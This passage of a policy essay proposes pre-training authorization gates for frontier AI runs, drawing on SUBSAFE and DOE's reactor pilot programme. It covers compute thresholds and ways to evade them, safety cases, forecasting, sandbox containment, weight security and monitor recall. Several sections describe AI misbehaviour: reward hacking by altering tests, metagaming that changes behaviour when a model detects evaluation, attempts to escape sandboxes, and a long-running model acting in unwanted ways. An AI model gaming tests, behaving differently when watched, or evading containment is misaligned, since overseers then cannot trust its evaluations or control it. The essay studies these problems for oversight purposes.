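SUBSAFE does not cover every hazard to a submarine. It does not address arson, for example, and the Navy eventually scrapped USS Miami after a shipyard worker set fire to it during an overhaul in 2012. SUBSAFE's record offers limited support for an AI gate because it concerns a small set of well-understood failures, most of which a competent engineer can measure.

### How the review fared under a deadline

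In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14301, which directed the Secretary of Energy to approve at least three reactors under a new pilot programme, with the goal of each reaching criticality by 4 July 2026, the 250th anniversary of American independence. DOE would authorize these reactors itself, without an NRC licence. Kathryn Huff, a former head of DOE's nuclear energy office, said that a research reactor usually takes at least two years to build once construction begins (Brumfiel 2026, *The Trump administration has secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules*).

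The Department of Energy's *Authorization Pathway for Nuclear Facilities* (DOE-STD-1271-2025) turned the president's instruction into a procedure. A company first signs a contract with DOE, and the two agree on which design rules apply. The company submits a preliminary safety analysis when the design is about half complete and a final one when the reactor is substantially built. DOE aims to approve each analysis, or return significant comments, within 45 days. DOE then conducts a single readiness review. Until that review is complete and the authorizing official has approved startup, the company may add only a limited amount of nuclear material to the reactor.

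The pathway also keeps hold points during startup testing, although the company recommends where to place them and DOE approves them. A joint test group, with at least one DOE representative, directs the tests.

An applicant can propose substitutes for many of the usual requirements, including the readiness review order itself, but DOE has to agree to any substitute. DOE sensibly allows none for the orders that let employees raise concerns and record differing professional opinions.

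The more serious problem is who authorizes startup. Under the pathway, the Secretary of Energy approves the startup of new reactors, as under the 2010 order, but the Secretary now also had to meet a presidential target with a deadline. SUBSAFE keeps these two responsibilities separate. Brumfiel reported that each company had access to a "Concierge Team", which included people from the Secretary's office and answered directly to the Secretary. Senior officials could use such a team to remove needless delays or to pressure junior reviewers who had found a real problem.

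DOE also rewrote the rules that the reviewers would apply. Brumfiel obtained more than a dozen revised orders that DOE had shared with the companies but had not published. The revisions cut over 750 pages, leaving about a third of the original length. DOE replaced seven security directives totaling more than 500 pages with one 23-page order. It also cut record-keeping requirements and dropped the rule that one engineer must take responsibility for understanding each critical safety system. DOE published the new rules about a month after NPR, the American public radio network, revealed them.

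A shorter rulebook can be as safe as a longer one. Huff thought at least one of the principles DOE had dropped deserved another look because companies had often applied it too strictly. That principle required operators to keep radiation doses as far below the limit as was reasonable. DOE says the deleted requirements were unnecessary and that safety has not suffered. Christopher Hanson, a former NRC chairman, doubted that the cuts would save time, since detailed rules had shown companies how to comply.

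The Department of Energy (2026) reports that it beat its target, with four reactors reaching criticality by the 4 July deadline. NPR's *Red, white and glowing blue* (2026) dates the first, Antares Nuclear's Mark-0, to 4 June and Valar Atomics' Ward 250 to 18 June. Deployable Energy's Unity also went critical in June. Aalo Atomics' Aalo-X followed early on 4 July, only eight months after Aalo broke ground.

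At least three of these were zero-power demonstrations, in which a core reaches criticality but produces almost no heat. The Department of Energy (DOE) used that term for the Mark-0 and Aalo-X tests, and World Nuclear News' *Valar Atomics achieves criticality in DOE Reactor Pilot Program* (2026) used it for Ward 250's. Soon afterwards, Ward 250 was producing tens of kilowatts of heat in a tentlike building in the Utah desert. The executive order had asked for criticality, which a company can reach long before it has a reactor that can run usefully. The order had also described a pilot programme for reactors outside the national laboratories, but DOE places both Mark-0 and Aalo-X at Idaho National Laboratory.

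Nick Touran, a nuclear engineer at a company outside the programme, was excited that companies were building small reactors after decades of talk. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a longtime critic of the industry, called the race essentially "an exercise in public relations". He thought the deregulation ignored lessons the industry had learned over decades.

There is a good case for a lighter review of a small reactor at almost no power, because it contains far fewer radioactive products than a commercial plant and has little heat to remove. DOE's older rules also let reviewers match their effort to the hazard. But the department changed the standard privately while its head was working to a deadline, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether the change was a sensible adjustment or a concession to the schedule. The successful startups do not settle the question, because a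 design can pass a zero-power test and still have faults that appear only when the reactor is hot.

Oklo's Groves reactor in Texas, one of the 11 projects DOE selected in August 2025, missed the deadline. DOE authorized its startup in late July, after a readiness review (World Nuclear News, *Oklo cleared to start up test reactor*, 2026), and it had gone critical by 6 August (World Nuclear News, *US test reactors achieve milestones*, 2026). The delay is limited evidence that the review was independent, because it is unclear whether the reviewers or construction caused it.

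For the pilot reactors, DOE had replaced its general readiness order with a shorter one, *Verification of Readiness to Startup or Restart Hazard Category 1 and 2* (2025). A month after the deadline, it applied much the same text across the department. DOE's *Verification of Readiness to Startup or Restart Hazard Category 1 and 2* (2026), or Order 425.1F, differs considerably from the 2010 version.

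| | Order of 2010 | Order of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews of a new reactor | Contractor's review, then DOE's | DOE's review only |
| Normal length of DOE's review | Not fixed | Three weeks, including one on site |
| Stop after which a restart needs review | 6 or 12 months, depending on hazard | 24 months |
| Who approves a restart after a long stop at a DOE site | Senior headquarters official or designee | Contractor's own senior official |
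| May team members review their own work? | No | Only if unavoidable; the leader never may |

The 2026 order also no longer requires a full DOE review before a facility that has violated one of its safety limits can restart, though managers can still order one. The order keeps the gate's core requirements that operators close pre-start findings and wait for a signed approval, and reviewers may still record a minority opinion.

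*NRC Finalizes Rule Allowing Reactor Applicants to Use DOE, DOW Demonstration Data* (Patel, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the NRC agreed to let commercial applicants use analyses and test data from reactors that the Departments of Energy and War had authorized, such as the pilot reactors. NRC reviewers will therefore sometimes depend on evidence from a plant that started under the faster procedure.

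## Which runs need authorization, and at what moment

The rule for an authorization gate has to specify which training runs it covers and when it applies, and both choices leave room for evasion. A reactor startup is easier to define because criticality is the same event in every reactor. A crew can't avoid it by dividing the fuel, since two piles that are each too small for a chain reaction produce no power if they are kept well apart. A training run has no such point. The model's abilities grow over weeks, and a developer who trains it in two stages ends up with much the same model as one who trains it in a single stage.

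Existing rules and proposals select runs by training compute, model capability, a measured score, or the run's rank among the company's own plans.

### Counting operations

Training compute is the most common trigger because a company can calculate it before the run starts. The usual estimate for a language model is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters, or weights, and D is the number of tokens, the fragments of text in the training data. Processing one token takes two operations per weight: multiplying the weight by a number and adding the result to a running total. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more operations per weight. A model with 1 trillion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens therefore needs 6 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP.

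| Run or line | FLOP |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act threshold | 10^25 |
| GPT-4 (Belfield's figure) | 2×10^25 |
| US executive order of 2023, since revoked | 10^26 |
| 1 trillion parameters, 20 trillion tokens | 1.2×10^26 |
| Grok 4 (Epoch AI's estimate) | 5×10^26 |

N should include only the weights the model uses for a given token. Many recent models send each token through a small part of the network. If the trillion-parameter model used a tenth of its weights at a time, the same training would take 1.2×10^25 FLOP, which is below the American threshold but above the European one.

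Neither threshold was written to require authorization before a training run starts. Under the EU AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose "systemic risk", and its developer must evaluate and reduce the risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* adopts the legal definitions of a covered model, but applies its risk process to models the company has already deployed, mostly to the public.

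A fixed threshold also covers more runs every year. Epoch AI identified Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first model in its data above 10^26 FLOP, and projected that there would soon be around 30. Unofficial estimates for the largest models of 2026, based on chip counts, are around 10^27 FLOP. That is plausible, since 200,000 chips with a peak speed of 2×10^15 operations per second, running at 40% of peak for 90 days, perform about 1.2×10^27 operations. Regulators could raise the threshold as runs grow, but better algorithms are a reason to lower it, since they let developers train more capable models with the same compute.

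### What one number leaves out

Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, argued that the case for compute thresholds was weakening. Thresholds had worked well while progress came from ever larger pretraining runs, because such runs need scarce chips and a great deal of energy, which regulators can track, and because researchers could roughly forecast a model's performance from its compute and data. But by January 2025, companies were reportedly disappointed with their latest large runs, and some researchers thought good training text was running out. Caputo expected progress to shift to other methods, such as having models reason at length before they answer. More companies could then reach the frontier, and a threshold based on pretraining would miss much of what made their models capable.

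OpenAI's next big release seemed to support this. Each earlier GPT model had used roughly 100 times the compute of the one before, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. On that trend GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP for pretraining, but OpenAI broke the pattern. Pretraining results that the company published in November 2026 also fit Caputo's account of those years. The results changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress must have come from later stages of training, as Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out.

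The same data are evidence against the idea that pretraining had reached its limit. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that OpenAI's prediction error has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Raschka (2026) concluded that pretraining has still not plateaued, in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. A narrower version of Caputo's practical point still holds. Pretraining and RL both add a lot of capability now, so a count that omits either will mislead.

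RL compute is harder to count. A model with N parameters uses about 2N operations to generate a token, and training on that token takes another 6N. Suppose a trillion-parameter model generates 10 trillion tokens while attempting tasks, and the developer trains on half of them. Generating the tokens takes 2×10^25 FLOP and training takes 3×10^25, so a company that reported only the training would leave out 40% of the total.

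Distillation creates a larger gap, because a small model trained on a large one's output can gain many of its abilities with little compute. If a model with 100 billion parameters is trained on 10 trillion tokens generated by the trillion-parameter model, its own training takes only 6×10^24 FLOP, which is below even the European threshold.

Checkpoints also make it easy to split a run. A company could describe a run of 1.2×10^26 FLOP as three runs of 4×10^25, each starting from the checkpoint where the last one stopped, and none would reach 10^26. Repeated fine-tuning, meaning further training of a finished model, can have the same effect without any intent to evade. A team might make small updates to its model every few weeks and have a much stronger model after a year, even though no single run crossed a threshold.

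One answer is to count all the compute that went into a model. Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes*, a set of policy proposals by Anthony Aguirre, defines a "compute causal graph" as all the computations that could have changed a model's output. The count for a fine-tuned model includes the original training, and the count for a distilled model includes the training of the larger one. If earlier data came from another model, that model's compute counts too, and the count continues back in this way until it reaches material that a person has significantly changed. The small distilled model above would count as about 1.46×10^26 FLOP: 1.2×10^26 to train its teacher, 2×10^25 to write the text and 6×10^24 for its own training. The three-part run would count as 1.2×10^26 FLOP, the same as if it had not been split.

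This closes the obvious loopholes, but a hospital that fine-tunes a frontier model to summarise patient notes would inherit the model's full compute total and exceed the threshold, even though it added almost nothing. A workable gate would need a second condition, such as a minimum amount of new compute or a noticeable gain in ability. This would also exempt routine restarts, but not a restart with new data, a new grader or five times as many chips.

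Aguirre's method also leaves out trial models that people examined and discarded. That makes sense if the concern is the surviving model, but it is a mistake for a launch gate, because a discarded model carried the same risks of theft and escape during training.

### Capability as the trigger

OpenAI ties its internal requirements to a model's capability rather than to FLOP. In August 2026, it required monitoring for all RL training and evaluations involving tools "for models of Sol capability or higher" (Sol is an earlier OpenAI model). On 7 August, it concluded that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It then extended the monitoring to every use of Astra with tools and applied its strictest security rules to Astra's training and testing. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the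 company also paused internal activities that did not meet the stricter requirements.

OpenAI decided that Astra had reached the Critical level only in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, more than three weeks after the tighter rules took effect. Applying the rules first seems right, because a company that waits for proof of a dangerous capability will do some of its riskiest training under rules meant for a weaker model.

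The approach leaves a lot to OpenAI's judgement, though, because its August announcement gives no test for deciding whether a new model has reached Sol's capability. The company also has a financial reason to decide that a model hasn't, since it estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute cost of the monitored work. Even so, OpenAI would like the law to follow a similar principle. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) called for mandatory "capability-based" national regulation.

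Aguirre proposes a more general test, based on whether a system is strong in autonomy, generality and intelligence. Strong intelligence means matching human experts at the tasks the system does best. A developer would have to register the training of a system that is strong in two of these, and would need prior approval of its safety and security plan for one that is strong in all three. The leading models of 2026 would presumably all be strong in all three, so the test would no longer distinguish between frontier runs.

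A relative test avoids that problem. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes waiting periods before companies use new models internally. The rule would cover a model family as soon as any of its checkpoints is substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. Because the comparison is always with that last model, a company could not avoid the rule by improving its models in small steps. Models below an absolute capability minimum would be exempt, and a company that wrongly classified a model as exempt would be penalized.

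All capability triggers are hard to apply at the start of pretraining, when there is no model to test. The company must either forecast the new model's capabilities or assume that it will be at least as capable as its predecessor. The assumption is cruder than a forecast but harder to manipulate.

### Scores and rank

A score would leave less to judgement. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed using log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss, to inform safety standards that developers would share. It measures how well a pretrained model predicts text that it did not see in training:

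L = −(1/T) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_T)

T is the number of tokens in the test text, and each p is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. Lower scores are better, and a model that always gave the right token a 50% chance would score 0.69. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki as expecting further transformative capabilities at scores of around 0.68 to 0.70, but not knowing what they will be.

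Loss is useful for a launch gate because developers can forecast it from the size of a run more easily than they can forecast any particular ability. But losses are hard to compare between companies. Suppose two companies' models each give the right word a 25% chance. If the first company's software treats the word as one token, its model's loss is 1.39 per token. If the second company's software splits the word into two tokens with a 50% chance each, the loss is 0.69 per token, though the prediction is equally good. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, so Anthropic's models would look closer to any fixed limit. OpenAI employees replied that adjusting for this was not hard, and dividing the total loss by characters instead of tokens would remove most of the difference.

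A more serious problem is that loss doesn't measure the effects of RL. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, made this point for the company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, though he also called loss an excellent research tool. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report, GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's overall measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137, while o3 scored 149. A limit on loss alone would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

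Kaplan also thought that companies could make the loss look worse without weakening the model, and that a limit on pretraining would push them towards RL, where he sees a greater risk of models departing from what people intend. He would also track the finished model's capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, likewise wants to track AI's share of the work of developing models.

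Scores for finished models reflect the effects of RL, but they are imprecise. On Epoch AI's capability index, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 155.1, with a range of 153.0 to 157.2, and GPT-5.3 Codex scored 156.2, with a range of 153.7 to 159.7. A threshold of 156 would separate the two models even though their ranges largely overlap. The scores also arrive too late to decide whether a model's own training run should be authorized, though the previous model's score can serve as evidence.

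A rule could require each company to get authorization for its largest planned run, which would avoid the need to set a threshold. OpenAI did something like this in the summer of 2026, when it held back its largest planned frontier RL run and used smaller runs to gather evidence. Singling out the largest run is sensible because a company's past experience covers that run least, and the rule adjusts as the company grows.

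Every company has a largest run, so a trigger based on rank would cover even a start-up whose models are years behind. It could also miss the second-largest run at a leading company, which may be more dangerous than anything a small rival could attempt. A company could try to avoid the trigger by planning two equal runs, or by keeping the size constant and relying on better algorithms. Rank works better as an addition to a compute or capability trigger than as a replacement.

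Since each trigger misses different runs, a developer would do best to require authorization whenever any one of them applies. Some harmless runs would be included, but they could get a short review, much as DOE let some restarts proceed on little more than a checklist. Including a harmless run would delay it by a few days, whereas a run that the rule missed would get no review.

### Where to put the gate

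The earliest possible gate is at the purchase of computing power. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. At this stage, a reviewer knows how many chips the company wants and where it will put them. The company can still change the building's security, its network connections and any hardware that reports how the chips are used. The revoked US order also set a threshold for data centres, at 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 of the chips in the earlier cost example. Aguirre proposes a threshold of 10^18, or about 1,000 chips, and would require clusters above it to get regular permission from a remote "governor" to continue computing.

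When a company buys chips, nobody can say what model they will train. Companies also use chips to run experiments and serve customers, and the owner may not be the developer. SpaceX, for example, rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google. Authorization at purchase is therefore more like approval to build computing capacity than approval to start a training run.

Just before pretraining, a reviewer can see the planned design, data and compute, along with tests of smaller models, and almost everything can still be changed. The data matter most, because a developer can leave out a dangerous subject before training but cannot reliably make a model forget it afterwards. The main drawback is that the reviewer has only a forecast of the new model, and forecasts can fail suddenly. From 2022 to early 2026, OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year. It then began to fall by 0.156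 a year, according to Cotra and Denain, so a forecast that extended the old trend would have been badly wrong.

Before RL starts, the company has a pretrained model it can test. It can no longer easily change what the model has read, but it can still change the tasks, the graders, the tools and the barriers around the test environments. These are worth checking because Anthropic has thousands of RL environments, and 凤凰网 reports that, by the company's own account, flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. OpenAI also chose the stage before RL for its proposed safety documentation.

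Tests of the pretrained model can still falsely reassure reviewers, because RL can add substantial capability. GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but o3 scored 22 points higher, and Lorica attributes much of that gain to RL. Reviewers therefore also need results from short trial runs of RL. If a company will accept only one full review, the best time for it is probably before RL, with a shorter check of data and security before pretraining. The pretrained weights already exist when the full review begins, so security against theft cannot wait until then.

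Further gates could come before each increase in scale, like the power plateaus of a new reactor. Reviewers would then have evidence from the same model, trained by the same method but with less compute. An RL run of 10^26 FLOP, with a first review at 10^24 and another at every doubling, would have seven reviews. If each took three days and 100,000 chips stood idle at $4.8 million a day, the reviews would cost about $100 million, on top of roughly $560 million for the run. Reviewing at every tenfold increase would require only two stops, but the last would come with 90% of the training still ahead.

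Training runs should stop for authorization at amounts of compute fixed in advance. annawang considered requiring each checkpoint to be tested before training could continue, but rejected the idea, partly because developers would respond by submitting fewer checkpoints. Developers couldn't do that if the stopping points were fixed. Fixed stopping points don't address annawang's other worry, that researchers would keep improving their methods during a delay and training would jump ahead when it resumed.

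*Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) compares holding back only models that look dangerous to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, when the brakes may work more slowly than the driver expects. A company could also discover better training methods in small experiments, and a thief could take those methods even if the company never launched a dangerous run. Westover would rather limit the total computing power that companies use for AI research. Such a limit would cover the experiments that a run-by-run gate misses, but it would not show whether a particular run's sandboxes and monitoring were working, so a company would still have reason to check them before starting the run.

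## What must be shown before a run starts

Before reviewers can authorize a training run, the developer has to give them evidence about a model that doesn't exist yet. A sensible submission would include a forecast of the model's abilities, test results from the previous model and from small pilot runs, and evidence that the training method leads to the intended behaviour. The developer would also have to show that the cluster is secure, the monitoring works and staff have practised stopping a run.

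OpenAI published a partial list of this kind in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on 28 September 2026. According to 卜's Chinese news report, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the documentation must cover three technical areas: alignment training (shaping the model to behave as its developers intend), containment and monitoring. A separate part of the guidelines covers review and veto.

OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star". It concedes that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complexity that nobody designed. For now, a run can go ahead with documentation that falls short of a full safety case. The three areas do not include a forecast of the new model's abilities. This gap is surprising, because how much containment a run needs depends on what the model will be able to do.

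### How a safety case is built

Engineers build a safety case from a claim, an argument, evidence and stated assumptions. The developer states in the claim what is safe enough and under which conditions. The argument breaks this claim into smaller ones until each is narrow enough to test, and the evidence is the record of those tests. The assumptions are whatever the argument relies on but doesn't prove. Writing them down lets a reviewer ask what would happen if one were false.

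*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies safety cases to developing a model, including training and fine-tuning, as well as to releasing it. Belfield suggested that regulators might one day ask for a structured case that a training run is acceptably safe, as they do when a company builds or operates a nuclear plant.

*Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026) explains that the developer has to choose the system's boundary and its operating conditions before collecting any evidence. If the boundary is too small, nobody examines some of the risks the developer is responsible for, and if it is too large, the developer has to answer for things it can't control. For a training run, the boundary should probably include the graders, the staff who can change the sandbox settings, and any team that borrows checkpoints for other work. The operating conditions might include the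 total compute, the tools the model may use, and the number of copies that may work together.

According to Long, safety engineers usually concentrate on a system's intended use and set aside deliberate attacks. But the developer of a training run also has to plan for thieves and for a model that may look for ways around its restrictions. Long doubts that established safety methods work for advanced AI at all, because applying them soon raises unsolved scientific questions.

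*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes four kinds of argument a developer can make: that its model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that controls would prevent one, that the model is trustworthy even though it could cause one, or that credible AI advisers judge it safe. The first argument was enough for the models of a few years ago, but it is much harder to make for a frontier run in 2026, when OpenAI could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities in a model it was still preparing for release.

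OpenAI, too, holds that alignment alone cannot yet be relied on to prevent harm during research, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. The company gives alignment more weight once employees or customers use the model, but during research it depends mainly on containment and monitoring, so the case for launching a run today is mostly an argument about those controls.

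### Doing the work before the final run

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Siméon Campos and colleagues, 2025) argues that companies can and should do much of their risk work before the final training run, partly because it is less of a burden then. A team can work out how a model might cause harm, choose danger thresholds and build safeguards while other staff are still planning the run. If the team starts after training, a finished and very expensive model earns nothing until the work is done.

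The framework pairs two measurements. A key risk indicator measures how dangerous the model is, such as its score on a test of hacking skill. A key control indicator measures how strong the safeguards are, such as the share of planted incidents that the monitors catch. For each level of risk, the company decides in advance what level of control it needs. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* uses the same pairing and asks companies to justify each pair before they develop the model. A company that picks the required safeguard after seeing the risk score will be tempted to pick the one it already has.

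Some evidence can't be ready at launch. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that AI safety cases neglect much of a system's life. In established safety engineering, the work begins with the first design decisions and continues until the system is scrapped. The file written for the gate should therefore be one version of a document that the developer started earlier and will revise as checkpoints appear.

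### Forecasting the loss

Pretraining loss, the measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text, is the easiest property to forecast. Jared Kaplan, now at Anthropic, and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2020 that loss falls as a power law in compute, data and model size, and that some of the trends held across more than seven orders of magnitude. A common form of the law for compute is

L(C) = E + a × C^(−b)

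C is the training compute, and E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited compute, because text is partly unpredictable. The developer estimates E, a and b from small runs and uses them to predict the loss of the large run. In this made-up example, E is 0.5, and every tenfold increase in compute removes a fifth of the loss above E.

| Compute (FLOP) | Loss above the floor | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
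| 10^22 (pilot) | 0.625 | 1.125 |
| 10^23 (pilot) | 0.500 | 1.000 |
| 10^24 (pilot) | 0.400 | 0.900 |
| 10^25 (forecast) | 0.320 | 0.820 |
| 10^26 (forecast) | 0.256 | 0.756 |

The method is sensitive to small errors. If the third pilot had come out at 0.905 instead of 0.900, the same calculation would give 0.778 for the full run, so an error of 0.005 in the pilot would shift the forecast by 0.022. The forecaster could not detect this error from the fit, because a curve with three constants can match any three points of this kind exactly. A fourth pilot would test whether the curve can predict a result it was not fitted to.

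The best-known successful prediction is of GPT-4's final loss. According to OpenAI's 2023 technical report, the company predicted it accurately by fitting a curve to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after the run began, whereas a launch gate would need it beforehand. But the prediction used none of the run's own results, so OpenAI could evidently have made it a few weeks earlier.

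### Forecasting abilities

Reviewers can't tell from a loss figure whether a model can break into a computer network. For GPT-4, OpenAI also tried to predict a specific skill, programming, by estimating how many of the 164 short exercises in a test called HumanEval the model would solve. It extrapolated from models trained with up to a thousandth of the compute. The company left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The prediction was very accurate for one fairly easy group and nearly as accurate for most of the others, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

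The same report includes a trend that reversed. In one test, models had to judge whether a person's decision to take a bet was sensible, given what the person knew at the time. Among earlier models, larger ones had done worse than smaller ones, apparently because the outcome of the bet influenced their answers. GPT-4 did far better, although extrapolating from the earlier results would have predicted a further decline.

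Skills are harder to extrapolate than loss, partly because a small change in a model's accuracy per step can greatly change how often it completes a long task. If a task has 20 steps and the model must get all of them right, it finishes 12% of the time at 90% accuracy per step, 36% at 95%, and 67% at 98%. Even a forecast precise enough to place per-step accuracy between 95% and 98% wouldn't tell reviewers whether the model will usually fail the task or usually complete it.

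Rare successes are also hard to predict. When a small model fails all 100 attempts at a task, its true success rate could be anywhere from zero to about 3%, and a curve fitted only to zeros can't show when the first success will come. OpenAI presumably left out the hardest exercises for this reason, but safety reviewers most want to know about the hardest tasks.

More recent results are mixed. METR measures the length of software task that a model completes half the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. In March 2025 it reported that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and was just under an hour for the best model of the time. Extending the trend to August, when OpenAI released GPT-5, gives about an hour and a half. METR measured 2 hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5, with a margin of error from roughly one hour to four and a half. The extrapolation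 was too low, but within that margin.

Forecasts of OpenAI's loss would have failed much more clearly in 2026, when the loss began to fall about seven times faster than before. But the old rate was a trend over calendar time, and it broke because OpenAI changed something about how it trained. A company that ran its pilots with the new method could have predicted the improvement. Pilots are therefore good evidence only for a main run that uses the same method, and the file should list every difference between them. More such breaks may follow. Kanchwala, in *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, reports a warning from OpenAI's chief scientist that AI-driven research could bring rapid breakthroughs in training as early as 2027.

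Even a perfect loss forecast would leave out what RL adds. O'Shei (2026), in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, points out that loss cannot show what an agent will do with an API key, a credential that lets software use an online service. He recommends testing checkpoints in isolated environments for task completion, respect for access limits and safety behaviour. This is good advice once training is underway, but there is no checkpoint before pretraining, so the developer should still forecast the loss, add a predicted range for each dangerous ability, and tell reviewers how far off its previous forecasts were.

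### The previous model and the pilot runs

The previous model and the pilot models make up for each other's weaknesses as evidence. The previous model is large and people have used it for months, so the developer has a record of what went wrong in practice, but it was trained with an older method. The pilots use the new method, but they are small and people have barely used them.

In August 2026, while OpenAI kept its largest planned RL run on hold, it used smaller runs to assess how the models behaved, check its safeguards and gather evidence of alignment. A small pilot run can also expose a faulty grader before the grader has scored millions of attempts. At the prices assumed earlier, an RL run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $560 million, so a pilot with 1% of the compute costs $5.6 million and one with 10% costs $56 million.

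The largest pilot is the most useful, provided staff fit their curves to the smaller pilots and write down what they expect from the largest before training it. Reviewers can then use the prediction error to judge how far to trust the forecast for the main run. If staff already know the result when they draw the curve, they will probably make the curve match it.

Pilots often miss problems that appear only when a model works for a long time. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model built to work alone for very long periods. The model behaved in unwanted ways that the company's existing evaluations had missed, and OpenAI paused access. The company found that its models remembered instructions less well in long sessions, and that training them to remember better helped them stay aligned for longer. It now wants evaluations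 to match the length of real tasks. A pilot of ten-minute tasks would be weak evidence about a run whose tasks last a day.

### Evidence of aligned behaviour

RL rewards whatever the grader scores highly, which may not be what the developer wanted. For example, a model asked to fix a program might change the test that checks it. Researchers call this reward hacking. Under the guidelines that 卜 describes, OpenAI wants automated and human reviews of the training data, better-tuned graders, and AI agents that find and fix flawed training environments. It would also track what it calls metagaming, in which a model recognises a test and changes its behaviour.

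Metagaming undermines the other behavioural evidence in a launch review. If a model behaves well only when it detects a test, a good score mostly measures how well it detects tests. Developers can look for this by comparing its behaviour in obvious and realistic tests, or by reading the reasoning it writes out before it acts, but neither method is conclusive.

Clean test results also provide limited assurance when a run is very large. If testers examine 3,000 attempts from a pilot and find no serious misbehaviour, they can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below one in 1,000. A main run of 10 million attempts could still produce up to 10,000 serious cases at that rate. Behavioural tests therefore can't justify relaxing the containment, although they can expose a bad method.

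OpenAI's best evidence came from incidents in which its own model had misbehaved. After it paused the long-running model, OpenAI built new evaluations from these incidents and found that improving the model's performance on them led to safer behaviour in actual use. It also replayed a small set of the situations with new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity. The replays were not exact, because the model may not misbehave the same way twice. Still, it is reasonable to ask a developer to show that its next run would not repeat the known faults of the last one.

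Faults can also pass from one model to another, because developers use models to write training data and to grade other models' attempts. IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) reports that OpenAI's guidelines would have developers keep such uses easy to trace, so that they can undo the effects if a model turns out to be misaligned. A launch file would therefore list every model that wrote data or graded attempts for the new run, along with any known problems with each.

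### A secure environment and protected weights

*Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), says that risks now emerge earlier, during development, and that progress in AI has outpaced several of the practices for managing them. A training run differs most from ordinary software in containment, because the developer has to assume that the program inside the sandbox may be trying to get out.

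OpenAI now trains frontier models without an internet connection, according to 日本時事新聞. It uses three layers of containment: a sandbox that limits what the model may do, virtual machines that separate its work from the underlying computers, and network barriers that cut the whole cluster off from the internet. Teams of the company's strongest models repeatedly try to get through these layers. OpenAI says it is stricter in research than after release because models in training haven't finished their safety training, researchers sometimes run thousands of agents together, and a run involves huge numbers of actions that no person looks at individually.

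SUBSAFE's rule about evidence would be useful here. Reviewers should give no weight to a manager's assurance that the sandbox is secure, or to an earlier test of a different cluster. They need a dated report on the environment as configured for this run, listing what the testers tried and what staff repaired. The guidelines also require developers to store records of all RL, evaluation and internal agent activity in a form that nobody can alter. Otherwise investigators may be unable to establish later what a model did.

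Besides containing the model, the developer has to protect its weights from theft. The weights of a trillion-parameter model, stored at two bytes each, fill two terabytes. At one gigabit a second, a thief could copy them in about four and a half hours. If the cluster's outgoing connections allow only ten megabits a second in total, copying takes more than 18 days, which gives the security staff a fair chance to notice. Reviewers can have this limit measured, whereas a general promise of strong security is hard to check. A limit doesn't help much against an employee who can walk out with a disk, so the file should also show who has physical access and who can approve a copy.

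### Working monitoring and a tested stop

OpenAI's guidelines call for monitors with high recall, meaning they catch a large share of actual incidents. A developer can measure recall by planting known examples of misbehaviour among ordinary records and counting how many trigger an alert.

Recall isn't enough by itself. Suppose a run of 10 million attempts contains 1,000 serious incidents. A monitor with 95% recall finds 950 of them and misses 50. If it also raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless attempts, it produces about 100,000 false alerts, or 2,500 a day over a 40-day run. The developer must therefore also report the false alarm rate and show that it has enough people or reliable automated checks to handle the alerts. Planted examples also have a limit, because they can test only for kinds of misbehaviour that somebody has already thought of.

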